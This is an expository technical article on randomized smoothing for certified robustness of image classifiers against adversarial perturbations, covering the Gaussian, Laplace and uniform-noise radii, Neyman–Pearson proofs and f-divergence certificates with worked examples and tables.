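# Certifying smoothed classifiers under arbitrary noise, and designing the best noise for a given norm

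## What a smoothed classifier is and what its certificate guarantees

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It works with any classifier and uses only its predictions. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most frequent class. The defender can then use the margin of the vote to compute a distance within which no change to the input can alter the outcome. The noise is usually Gaussian, but other distributions also work, and different distributions give guarantees against different kinds of change.

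### Adversarial perturbations

These changes are called adversarial perturbations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if it lies within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a faint pattern is added. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made that image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by changing each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

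They explain why such a small change is enough using a linear function of n inputs whose weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a perturbation that leads a model to caption a military tank as an ambulance.

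Stronger attacks have broken most proposed defences. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this pattern and cites one study that circumvented 13 defences. A failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one succeeding, so a proof is worth having. But exact verification takes a lot of computation, and none of the exact methods surveyed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. NIST lists it with adversarial training and formal verification as one of three classes of defence that have held up, and notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

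### Three ways to measure a change

Any guarantee needs a definition of "small". An image is a list of d numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, d is 3,072. For ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 150,528 at the usual resolution. A perturbation v is another list of d numbers, and three norms are in common use for its size:

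- **L1**, the sum of the absolute changes |vᵢ|. The attacker has a fixed total to spend and may pile it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.
- **L2**, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is ordinary Euclidean length. Cohen and colleagues give a sense of scale: an L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.
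- **L-infinity**, the largest single change. The attacker may nudge every pixel at once, each by up to the same limit.

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the dimension, because the same perturbation can be tiny in one norm and large in another. For example, changing every value in an image by one brightness level gives a perturbation of L-infinity size 0.004 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its L2 size is 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, and its L1 size is 12 on CIFAR-10 and 590 on ImageNet.

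L1 attacks can succeed without heavily altering a few pixels, though people often associate them with such changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks on undefended classifiers, with a total budget of 4 on small images and 20 on ImageNet. The attacks flipped between 64% and 97% of the models' correct classifications. When the change to any one value was also capped at 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success.

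Carlini and Wagner (2016) use these norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but acknowledge that none of them matches human perception exactly. For example, stickers on a stop sign can mislead a classifier without confusing drivers, and a certificate for small L2 changes does not protect against them.

### From base classifier to smoothed classifier

Call the original classifier f the base classifier. Choose a noise distribution and write δ for a random draw from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

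g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + δ) = c).

The probability that the base classifier returns this winning class is the top-class probability, ρ. Every certificate below starts from it.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that the vote is stable because the distributions of noisy copies of x and of a nearby x′ overlap heavily, so the class probabilities can change only slowly as the input moves. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 per coordinate, a perturbation of L2 length 0.1 can shift the vote share of any class by at most 8 percentage points for any base classifier, however erratic.

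Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as "drowning out" the perturbation, and it is far larger. On ImageNet, a typical noise vector at that setting has L2 length 194. This length overstates the protection, which depends on the noise's spread along the direction of the attack. The standard deviation along any single direction is only 0.5.

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but the vote is useless if the base classifier fails on noisy images. Clean training images contain nothing like these noisy inputs, so the base classifier is usually trained on images with the same noise added.

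### The Gaussian radius and the test behind it

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed prediction cannot change under any perturbation of L2 length less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ),

provided ρ exceeds 1/2. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse; the proof, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comes in the next section. R is the certified radius. Take σ = 0.5 and suppose the base classifier returns "panda" on 90% of noisy copies. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.64. An attacker who stays within that radius could change one pixel by 163 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 each, and the smoothed classifier would still return "panda".

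The formula is special to the Gaussian, but the test behind it is not. At the original input the other classes together hold probability 1 − ρ. Shift the noise by the attacker's perturbation v, and ask how much probability they could hold now, in the worst case over all base classifiers consistent with ρ. If the answer is below 1/2 for every v the attacker may choose, the predicted class still has a majority and the prediction is safe. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call this worst case the growth function, G(1 − ρ, v), and write the test as

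G(1 − ρ, v) < 1/2 for every allowed v.

In the panda example, the other classes start at 0.1. A perturbation of length 0.3 can raise them to at most 0.25, and they cannot reach 1/2 unless the perturbation has length at least 0.64.

Treating all the other classes as one can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues also prove a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the top class and p_B is that of the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even when no class has a majority. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.2 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of 0.18, while the simpler test certifies nothing. However, the simpler test needs a bound on only one probability, and Yang and colleagues observe that implementations usually set p_B to 1 − p_A anyway.

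A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays constant, but that prediction may be wrong. The base classifier remains as fragile as before. In the terms Zargarbashi and colleagues use, the certificate is sound but not complete, so an input that fails the test may still be safe. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, its weights, the clean image and everything else except the fresh noise drawn at test time.

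### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has three steps.

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on ρ that fails with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
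3. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the winner of the first vote may be ahead partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate of ρ upward. The bound in step 2 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is roughly the smallest ρ under which a count this high would still have probability α. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to "panda", the bound is about 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on protecting image hashes, keeps the two separate samples and the formula, and *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats the same procedure as the baseline to beat.

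Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park and colleagues, who want to reduce this time, convert it to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster, often needing only 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds. The certificate does not guarantee that the user gets an answer. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to bring the vote close to even. The ideal smoothed prediction stays the same, but a finite sample then cannot determine the winner, so the procedure abstains.

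Sampling also limits the radius. If the top class has true probability p, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower confidence bound on p of only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 that bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8. A Gaussian certificate with this many samples therefore never exceeds about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere and so is robust at any distance. The limit rises very slowly with n, and reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes and 5σ about 24 million.

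Near the ceiling, the radius is also very sensitive to ρ. With the usual 100,000 samples, raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

### Comparing smoothed classifiers

The standard metric is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Some papers report the average radius instead, but Sun and colleagues show that this can favor a much worse classifier. On a dataset split evenly between two classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified radius of 3.8 on half the images and 0 on the rest, at σ = 1 and 100,000 samples. Its average is 1.9, while a classifier that gets every image right with ρ = 0.9 averages only 1.3. Their certified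 accuracies at radius 1 are 50% and 100%, which makes the difference clear.

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at L2 radius 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. The largest radius they could certify at that σ was 0.95, so radius 1 needed more noise. At σ = 0.5, they certified 37% of images at radius 1, and ordinary accuracy fell to 57%. At σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

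Wider noise gives larger radii by wiping out more of the image. Yang and colleagues note that extremely wide noise makes the smoothed classifier almost constant, which makes it extremely robust but useless. A comparison between two noise distributions therefore has to hold the amount of noise fixed, or it may only reward the wider one. Matching their scale parameters λ doesn't do this, because uniform noise between −λ and λ has a root mean square of 0.58λ per coordinate, while Laplace noise with scale λ has 1.41λ. Yang and colleagues define the noise level for any distribution by σ² = E‖δ‖₂²/d, the mean squared noise per coordinate, which for the Gaussian is the familiar σ². They train models over the same range of σ for every distribution and report the best certified accuracy each one reaches at each radius. Even at equal σ, one noise may leave more of the image recognizable to the base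 classifier than another, and that difference shows up in ρ.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would certify robustness in other norms, as the Gaussian does in L2. One question this raises is how large a radius a given ρ certifies for an arbitrary noise distribution and norm. Another is which distribution, among those with the same σ, certifies the largest radius in that norm.

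## 2018–2019: from privacy bounds to exact certificates by the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The first method for turning ρ into a certified radius came from differential privacy. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of the output, so the output reveals almost nothing about that record. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Adding suitable noise then ensures that a small perturbation of the image barely changes the distribution of the classifier's output.

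### The privacy bound

The privacy guarantee has two parameters, here β and γ. For any inputs x and x′ within a distance r of each other, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output at x is in S) ≤ e^β · P(output at x′ is in S) + γ.

When β and γ are small, the two output distributions are nearly the same. Laplace noise, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ) in each coordinate, gives β = r/λ and γ = 0 for inputs at L1 distance r. Gaussian noise gives γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2r²)) at L2 distance r, for any β up to 1. The guarantee still holds after any further computation on the noisy image, so it also covers the class that any base classifier returns.

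Lecuyer and colleagues use the inequality in both directions. When the input moves from x to x′, the probability of the top class can fall no lower than (ρ − γ)/e^β. The other classes together start at 1 − ρ and can rise no higher than e^β(1 − ρ) + γ. The prediction is safe if the top class stays ahead even then, which rearranges to

ρ > e^(2β)(1 − ρ) + (1 + e^β)γ.

For Laplace noise this gives an L1 radius of (λ/2) log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or 1.10λ at ρ = 0.9.

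The bound produced the first certificates for a network of ImageNet size. Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of a ready-made ImageNet classifier. They certified about 60% of test images at L2 radius 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. A radius of 0.1 covers a change of up to 25 brightness levels in one pixel value.

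The argument is loose because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. In the Laplace example, at a distance of 1.10λ, it allows the top class's probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while the total probability of the other classes rises from 0.1 to 0.3. These probabilities must sum to 1, but 0.3 + 0.3 is only 0.6.

The privacy bound is looser for Gaussian noise, because the formula for γ is a convenient overestimate. For a shift of half a standard deviation and β = 1, the formula gives γ = 0.17, but the inequality holds for γ as small as 0.007. The limit β ≤ 1 also caps the radius at 0.57σ, even for a base classifier with ρ = 1. Cohen and colleagues rewrote the bound in their own notation, and at ρ = 0.9 their version gives a radius of 0.39σ. The exact radius is 1.28σ, more than three times as large. Li and colleagues had meanwhile closed part of the gap with Rényi divergence,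 another measure of the distance between distributions.

### Certification as a hypothesis test

Cohen and colleagues closed the remaining gap in 2019 with the Neyman–Pearson lemma from classical statistics. Suppose a statistician sees a single point and has to decide whether it came from noise centred at x or at x + v. A test is defined by a region, and the statistician answers "x + v" whenever the point lands inside it. The false-alarm rate is the region's probability under the noise centred at x, and the power is its probability under the noise centred at x + v.

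The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies the most powerful test with a given false-alarm rate. Its region consists of the points with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning those that are most likely under the shifted noise relative to the unshifted noise.

The region where the base classifier returns a class other than the predicted one has probability 1 − ρ under the noise at x, which corresponds to a test's false-alarm rate. Its probability under the noise at x + v is the vote share of the other classes after the attack, which corresponds to the test's power. The most damaging base classifier therefore corresponds to the most powerful test with false-alarm rate 1 − ρ, and its power is the growth function G(1 − ρ, v).

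To prove this, let P₀(U) be the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in a region U, and P_v(U) the probability that a noisy copy of x + v does. Let q be the density of the noise and z a position measured from x, so that the likelihood ratio at z is q(z − v)/q(z). Let S contain the points with the highest ratios, down to the threshold κ at which P₀(S) = 1 − ρ. If many points have a ratio of exactly κ, S includes only enough of them to reach this probability.

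Let U be any other region with P₀(U) = 1 − ρ. Since S and U have equal probability under P₀, the part of S outside U and the part of U outside S have the same probability m under P₀. The ratio is at least κ throughout the first part, so its shifted probability is at least κm. The ratio is at most κ throughout the second part, so its shifted probability is at most κm. Hence P_v(U) ≤ P_v(S), and G(1 − ρ, v) = P_v(S).

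In the attacker's best case, the chosen points have as much shifted probability as possible, while their total unshifted probability is at most 1 − ρ. The attacker achieves this by choosing points in decreasing order of likelihood ratio, which is shifted probability divided by unshifted probability, until the limit is reached.

Nothing in the proof depends on the shape of the noise, so the same four steps apply to any distribution with a density:

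1. Write down the likelihood ratio for a shift v.
2. Collect the points with the highest ratio until the region has probability 1 − ρ under the unshifted noise.
3. Compute the probability of that region under the shifted noise, which is G(1 − ρ, v).
4. Find the largest r for which G(1 − ρ, v) stays below 1/2 for every v of size less than r.

### Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise the squared terms in z cancel, and the likelihood ratio is

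exp( (v·z)/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through v·z and grows steadily in the direction of the attack. The points with the highest ratio therefore form a half-space beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to v.

Let u be the coordinate of z along v. Under the unshifted noise, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space u ≥ a has probability 1 − ρ when a = σΦ⁻¹(ρ). The shift moves the mean of u to ‖v‖₂ and changes nothing else. The half-space then has probability

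G(1 − ρ, v) = Φ( ‖v‖₂/σ − Φ⁻¹(ρ) ).

This is below 1/2 exactly when ‖v‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(ρ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(ρ). Step 4 is trivial here because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of v matters.

The version with a runner-up class uses two half-spaces. The top class loses the most probability when it fills the half-space opposite the attack direction, and the runner-up gains the most when it fills one in the attack direction. These half-spaces don't overlap as long as p_A + p_B ≤ 1, so a single base classifier can realise both worst cases, which was not possible in the privacy argument.

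Cohen and colleagues show that the guarantee need not get weaker as images get larger, even though the formula doesn't contain the dimension d. If an image has twice the width and height, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ, keep the same ρ and certify twice the radius. A perturbation copied onto the larger image also doubles in L2 length, so the protection against it is unchanged.

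Salman and colleagues soon derived the same radius from a smoothness property, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most ‖v‖₂/σ when the input moves by v. If that probability starts at ρ, the input must move at least σΦ⁻¹(ρ) before the probability falls to 1/2, where Φ⁻¹ is zero.

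### Laplace noise against L1 attacks

Laplace noise has density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), so its likelihood ratio is

exp( (‖z‖₁ − ‖z − v‖₁)/λ ).

By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds e^(r/λ) for a shift of L1 size r. No region can therefore grow by more than that factor, and G(1 − ρ, v) ≤ e^(r/λ)(1 − ρ) whichever pixels the attacker changes. The bound stays below 1/2 as long as

r < R = −λ log(2(1 − ρ)).

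Teng, Lee and Yuan derived this radius in 2019. At ρ = 0.9 it is 1.61λ, compared with 1.10λ from the privacy bound. The inequality in the derivation is the privacy guarantee with β = r/λ and γ = 0. So for Laplace noise, the guarantee gives the exact radius when the defender applies it only to the other classes taken together.

An attack on a single coordinate shows that the radius cannot be larger. With v = (r, 0, …, 0), the ratio reaches its maximum of e^(r/λ) wherever z₁ ≥ r, a half-space with unshifted probability ½e^(−r/λ). For every r up to R, this half-space is large enough to hold the other classes' entire probability 1 − ρ. If the base classifier puts the other classes there, the attack multiplies their probability by the full e^(r/λ). Splitting the shift evenly over two coordinates weakens the attack, because the ratio then reaches its maximum only where both z₁ and z₂ are at least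 r/2, a region with half the probability.

When r exceeds R, the half-space with z₁ ≥ r is too small, so the worst region has to include points with a lower ratio. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the worst-case probability of the top class as 1 − e^(r/λ)(1 − ρ) for r up to R and e^(−r/λ)/(4(1 − ρ)) for larger r. Both expressions equal 1/2 at R.

On CIFAR-10 the better formula is worth a few percentage points. A comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), with base classifiers trained on noisy images, has the following certified accuracies for Laplace noise:

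| L1 radius | Privacy bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| 1.0 | 33.2% | 38.8% |
| 1.5 | 21.6% | 24.1% |
| 2.0 | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 7.1% |

The reversal at radius 2.0 is odd because, for the same λ and ρ and with all the other classes taken together, the exact formula never gives the smaller radius. Something else must also differ between the two sets of results, so the gaps at the other radii only roughly measure what the formula adds.

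### Uniform noise on a cube

In 2019 Lee, Yuan and colleagues, in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, worked out the case where each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x are spread evenly over a cube centred at x, and those of x + v over a cube of the same size centred at x + v. Within these cubes, the likelihood ratio takes only three values. It is infinite in the part of the shifted cube outside the original, 1 where the cubes overlap, and 0 in the part of the original cube outside the shifted one.

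The worst base classifier gives the other classes all of the newly reached part. This costs them nothing, because no noisy copy of x ever lands there. It then spends the 1 − ρ inside the overlap, where each unit of probability keeps its value. If O is the share of the cube that overlaps, then

G(1 − ρ, v) = (1 − O) + (1 − ρ),

and the prediction is safe when O > 3/2 − ρ.

The overlap is the product of the factors 1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ) over all coordinates. For a fixed L1 budget r, this product is smallest when the attacker spends everything on one coordinate, and it then equals 1 − r/(2λ). The certified L1 radius is therefore

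R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

Lee and colleagues offered this as a warm-up example and called the radius "inadequate" because it can never exceed λ, however large ρ is. They underrated this certificate, which had produced the best L1 results to date according to *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (2021).

The same noise works poorly against L-infinity attacks. The attacker can shift every coordinate by r at once, which shrinks the overlap to (1 − r/(2λ))^d, and the radius becomes 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)). On CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the L1 radius is 0.69, while the L-infinity radius is only 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level.

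Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise have the same formula for the L1 radius. Yang and colleagues later proved that if the coordinates of the noise are independent draws from one symmetric distribution whose log-density is concave, the exact L1 radius is the point below which a single coordinate falls with probability ρ. This is because, as in the Gaussian derivation, the other classes occupy everything beyond that point along one axis, and their probability reaches 1/2 when the centre of the noise reaches their boundary.

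With the noise level σ held equal, the formula gives these L1 radii, in multiples of σ:

| ρ | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is moderately clear, and Laplace noise does when it is nearly unanimous. In practice, ρ also depends on the noise distribution.

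### Regions of constant likelihood ratio

The cube calculation was easy because the likelihood ratio took only a few values. Lee and colleagues turned this into a general method by dividing the space into regions on which the ratio is constant. Only the fraction of each region assigned to the other classes matters, so optimising over all possible base classifiers reduces to choosing one number between 0 and 1 for each region. The solution assigns regions to the other classes in decreasing order of likelihood ratio until the budget of 1 − ρ runs out, usually partway through a region.

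The method also works for noise that has no density. Lee and colleagues use it for inputs whose coordinates take K + 1 possible values, such as the 256 levels of a pixel. The noise keeps each coordinate with probability a and changes it to each of the K other values with probability b = (1 − a)/K. They measure the attack by the number of coordinates it changes, often called the L0 norm.

For example, suppose the input consists of zeros and ones, with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9. If the attacker flips one coordinate, a noisy copy shows the flipped value there with probability 0.2 before the attack and 0.8 after it. In the worst case, the other classes' total probability of 0.1 lies entirely in that region and grows fourfold to 0.4, which is still below 1/2, so the prediction is safe. If the attacker flips two coordinates, a noisy copy shows both flipped values with probability 0.04 before the attack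 and 0.64 after it. The other classes can now fill the whole region, which brings their total probability above 1/2. The certified radius is therefore one flip.

The certificate can be computed for real images because the likelihood ratio depends on only two counts. If a noisy image differs from the original in i coordinates and from the attacked image in j, the ratio is (a/b)^(i − j). There are at most (d + 1)² combinations of i and j, about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, while the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits. By symmetry, the certificate depends only on how many coordinates the attacker changed, not which ones. The defender can therefore compute in advance the smallest ρ that certifies each number of changes, then certify any image by looking up its ρ.

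### What "tight" means

All of these certificates are tight in the sense that, for any distance beyond the certified radius, there is a base classifier with exactly this ρ at x whose smoothed prediction changes under some perturbation of that size. The proof constructs this classifier by making it return another class throughout the worst region. Since the defender knows nothing about the base classifier except ρ, it could be this one, so no argument from ρ alone can give a larger radius.

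For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues prove that every perturbation longer than R changes the smoothed prediction for some base classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. The set of provably safe perturbations is therefore exactly an L2 ball, which makes L2 the natural norm for Gaussian noise. For uniform noise, the certified L1 ball is the largest that fits inside the safe set, but the set also contains perturbations outside the ball. At ρ = 0.9, an attacker who splits a perturbation evenly between two pixel values needs a 13% larger L1 norm than one who changes a single value, and one who spreads it over thousands needs a 28% larger norm.

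The certified radius is tight for the worst base classifier, but the real one may be far more robust. For a linear classifier with two classes, the Gaussian radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues also construct a classifier on the number line that returns one class inside an interval around 0 and another outside it. If the interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.66 and σ = 1, the outer class wins the vote at x = 0 with ρ = 0.51, which certifies a radius of only 0.025. Yet the smoothed classifier returns the outer class at every point on the line, because moving x away from 0 only makes the noisy input less likely to land in the interval.

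Neural networks lie somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, allowing perturbations longer than each image's certified radius R. They found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. These figures understate how common such examples are, since the attack took only 20 gradient steps and optimised a substitute for the attacker's real objective. Even so, the true radius is less than twice the certified one for about half of the images, which limits what a better certificate could achieve.

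### Where the recipe stalls

The proof covers every noise density, but the calculation often can't be carried out. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the worst region. For Gaussian noise, the region is a half-space, and its probability reduces to a single value of Φ. If the density instead falls off as exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the region consists of the points that are farther from x than from x + v by at least some fixed amount, and its boundary is a hyperboloid. If the density falls off as exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), the likelihood ratio depends on which coordinate is largest before the shift and which is largest after it, so the region breaks up into many pieces. In both of these cases, the defender needs the region's probability in thousands of dimensions, under both the shifted and the unshifted noise.

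Step 4 adds a search over directions, since each v has its own worst region. Symmetry made the search unnecessary for Gaussian noise, and a one-line inequality gave the worst direction for Laplace and uniform noise against L1. Without such an argument, computing G along one direction gives only an upper limit on the radius, because another direction may be worse. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, checking only shifts along a single axis would give an L-infinity radius of 0.69, about 2,400 times the true value.

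## 2019–2020: certificates from f-divergences

The exact certificate requires the probability of the worst region, which is too hard to compute for many noise distributions. The defender can instead summarise the difference between the shifted and unshifted noise in one number, a divergence, and work out how large it must be before the vote can change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) did this with the Rényi divergence. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to a family of divergences and to any noise distribution.

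### What an f-divergence measures

As before, P₀ is the distribution of noisy copies of x and P_v that of noisy copies of x + v. Write w(z) for the likelihood ratio at a point z. If v is zero, w equals 1 everywhere. An f-divergence measures how far w strays from 1:

D_f(P_v‖P₀) = E₀[f(w)],

where E₀ is the average over noisy copies of x, and f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. If the shifted noise can reach points that the unshifted noise cannot, the divergence has an extra term for them, which is infinite for some choices of f. Four divergences matter here:

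- **Total variation** has f(w) = ½|w − 1|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P_v and P₀ give to any one region.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** has f(w) = w log w. It equals the average of log w over noisy copies of x + v.
- **Hockey-stick divergence** of order κ ≥ 1 has f(w) = max(w − κ, 0), whose graph is flat up to κ and then rises. At κ = 1 it equals total variation.
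- **Rényi divergence** of order t is log(E₀[wᵗ])/(t − 1). It is an increasing function of an f-divergence, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. As t approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as t grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

All f-divergences shrink or stay the same when the same function is applied to both distributions. A classifier is such a function. It turns the two distributions of noisy images into two lists of class probabilities, which replaces w with its average over each class's region. Since f is convex, this averaging cannot increase the average of f(w). Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the defender can therefore analyse the noise alone and apply the result to any network.

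### The certificate in two steps

Li and colleagues proved that if two lists of class probabilities have different top classes, the Rényi divergence between them must exceed a certain threshold. With all the other classes taken together, the threshold is −log(2M), where

M = ( (ρ^(1−t) + (1 − ρ)^(1−t))/2 )^(1/(1−t))

is a kind of average of ρ and 1 − ρ. For Gaussian noise and a shift of L2 length r, the Rényi divergence of order t is tr²/(2σ²). As long as this is below the threshold, the prediction cannot change. Every order above 1 gives a valid radius, so the defender takes the largest. At ρ = 0.9 the best order is near 1.5 and the radius is 1.03σ, compared with 0.39σ from the privacy bound and the exact 1.28σ.

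The general method has the same structure.

1. For each chosen divergence D_f, find a number τ that D_f(P_v‖P₀) does not exceed for any shift v the attacker may use.
2. Forget that the attacker can only shift the noise. Allow every distribution whose divergences from P₀ are within the bounds, and check whether any of them changes the vote.

The second step looks harder than the original problem, since the attacker now has far more distributions to choose from, but it reduces to three numbers. Let the predicted class have probability p_A before the attack, the runner-up p_B and the rest p_C. The attacker picks new probabilities a, b and c to

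minimise a − b, subject to a + b + c = 1 and D_f((a, b, c)‖(p_A, p_B, p_C)) ≤ τ for each chosen divergence.

If the minimum is positive, the prediction is safe. The problem is convex and takes almost no time to solve. Three numbers are enough because the attacker gains nothing by treating points of the same class differently. Suppose a class's region is split into two halves of equal probability, and an attacking distribution multiplies the density by 2 in one half and by 4 in the other. Multiplying by 3 throughout gives the same class probability, and convexity ensures that the divergence is no larger.

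### Gaussian noise with the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same σ and centres r apart is r²/(2σ²). This value is the bound τ for all shifts of L2 length up to r.

For the second step, take all the other classes together, so that the original probabilities are ρ and 1 − ρ. To change the prediction, the attacker has to bring both to 1/2. The divergence this requires is

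½ log( (1/2)/ρ ) + ½ log( (1/2)/(1 − ρ) ) = −½ log(4ρ(1 − ρ)).

Setting r²/(2σ²) equal to this gives the certified radius

R = σ√(−log(4ρ(1 − ρ))).

At ρ = 0.9, the required divergence is 0.51 and the radius is 1.01σ. When the defender bounds the runner-up class's probability separately, the required divergence becomes −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²). *CRFL* (2021) derives this in full.

The radius is a fifth smaller than the exact one because the second step includes distributions that no shift can produce. The distribution that raises the other classes' probability from 0.1 to 0.5 with the least divergence multiplies the original density by 5 throughout their region and by 5/9 everywhere else. A shifted Gaussian's likelihood ratio instead rises steadily from near zero on one side to arbitrarily large values on the other, so part of its divergence comes from differences within each region, which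 do not help the attacker. A shift of 1.01σ therefore raises the other classes' probability to at most 0.39.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, compared several divergences for Gaussian noise, but two of the formulas are wrong. The KL divergence lacks a factor of 1/2, which makes its radius too small by a factor of √2. The formula for total variation gives 2σΦ⁻¹(ρ), twice the exact radius, so it cannot be a valid certificate. With both corrected, and with the other classes taken together, the radii in multiples of σ are:

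| ρ | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | KL | Best Rényi order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.80 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

The squared Hellinger divergence has f(w) = ½(√w − 1)², and the chi-squared divergence has f(w) = (w − 1)². Hayes ranks chi-squared above KL, but after the correction they give the same radius in this two-class setting. Total variation is almost exact when the vote is close, but its radius never exceeds 1.35σ, even at ρ = 1. None of these divergences gives the largest radius at every ρ.

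### Why hockey-stick divergences remove the slack

The hockey-stick divergence of order κ has a second description. For κ ≥ 1 it is the largest value of P_v(U) − κP₀(U) over all regions U. Call this value ε. The other classes start with probability 1 − ρ, so after the attack they have at most

κ(1 − ρ) + ε.

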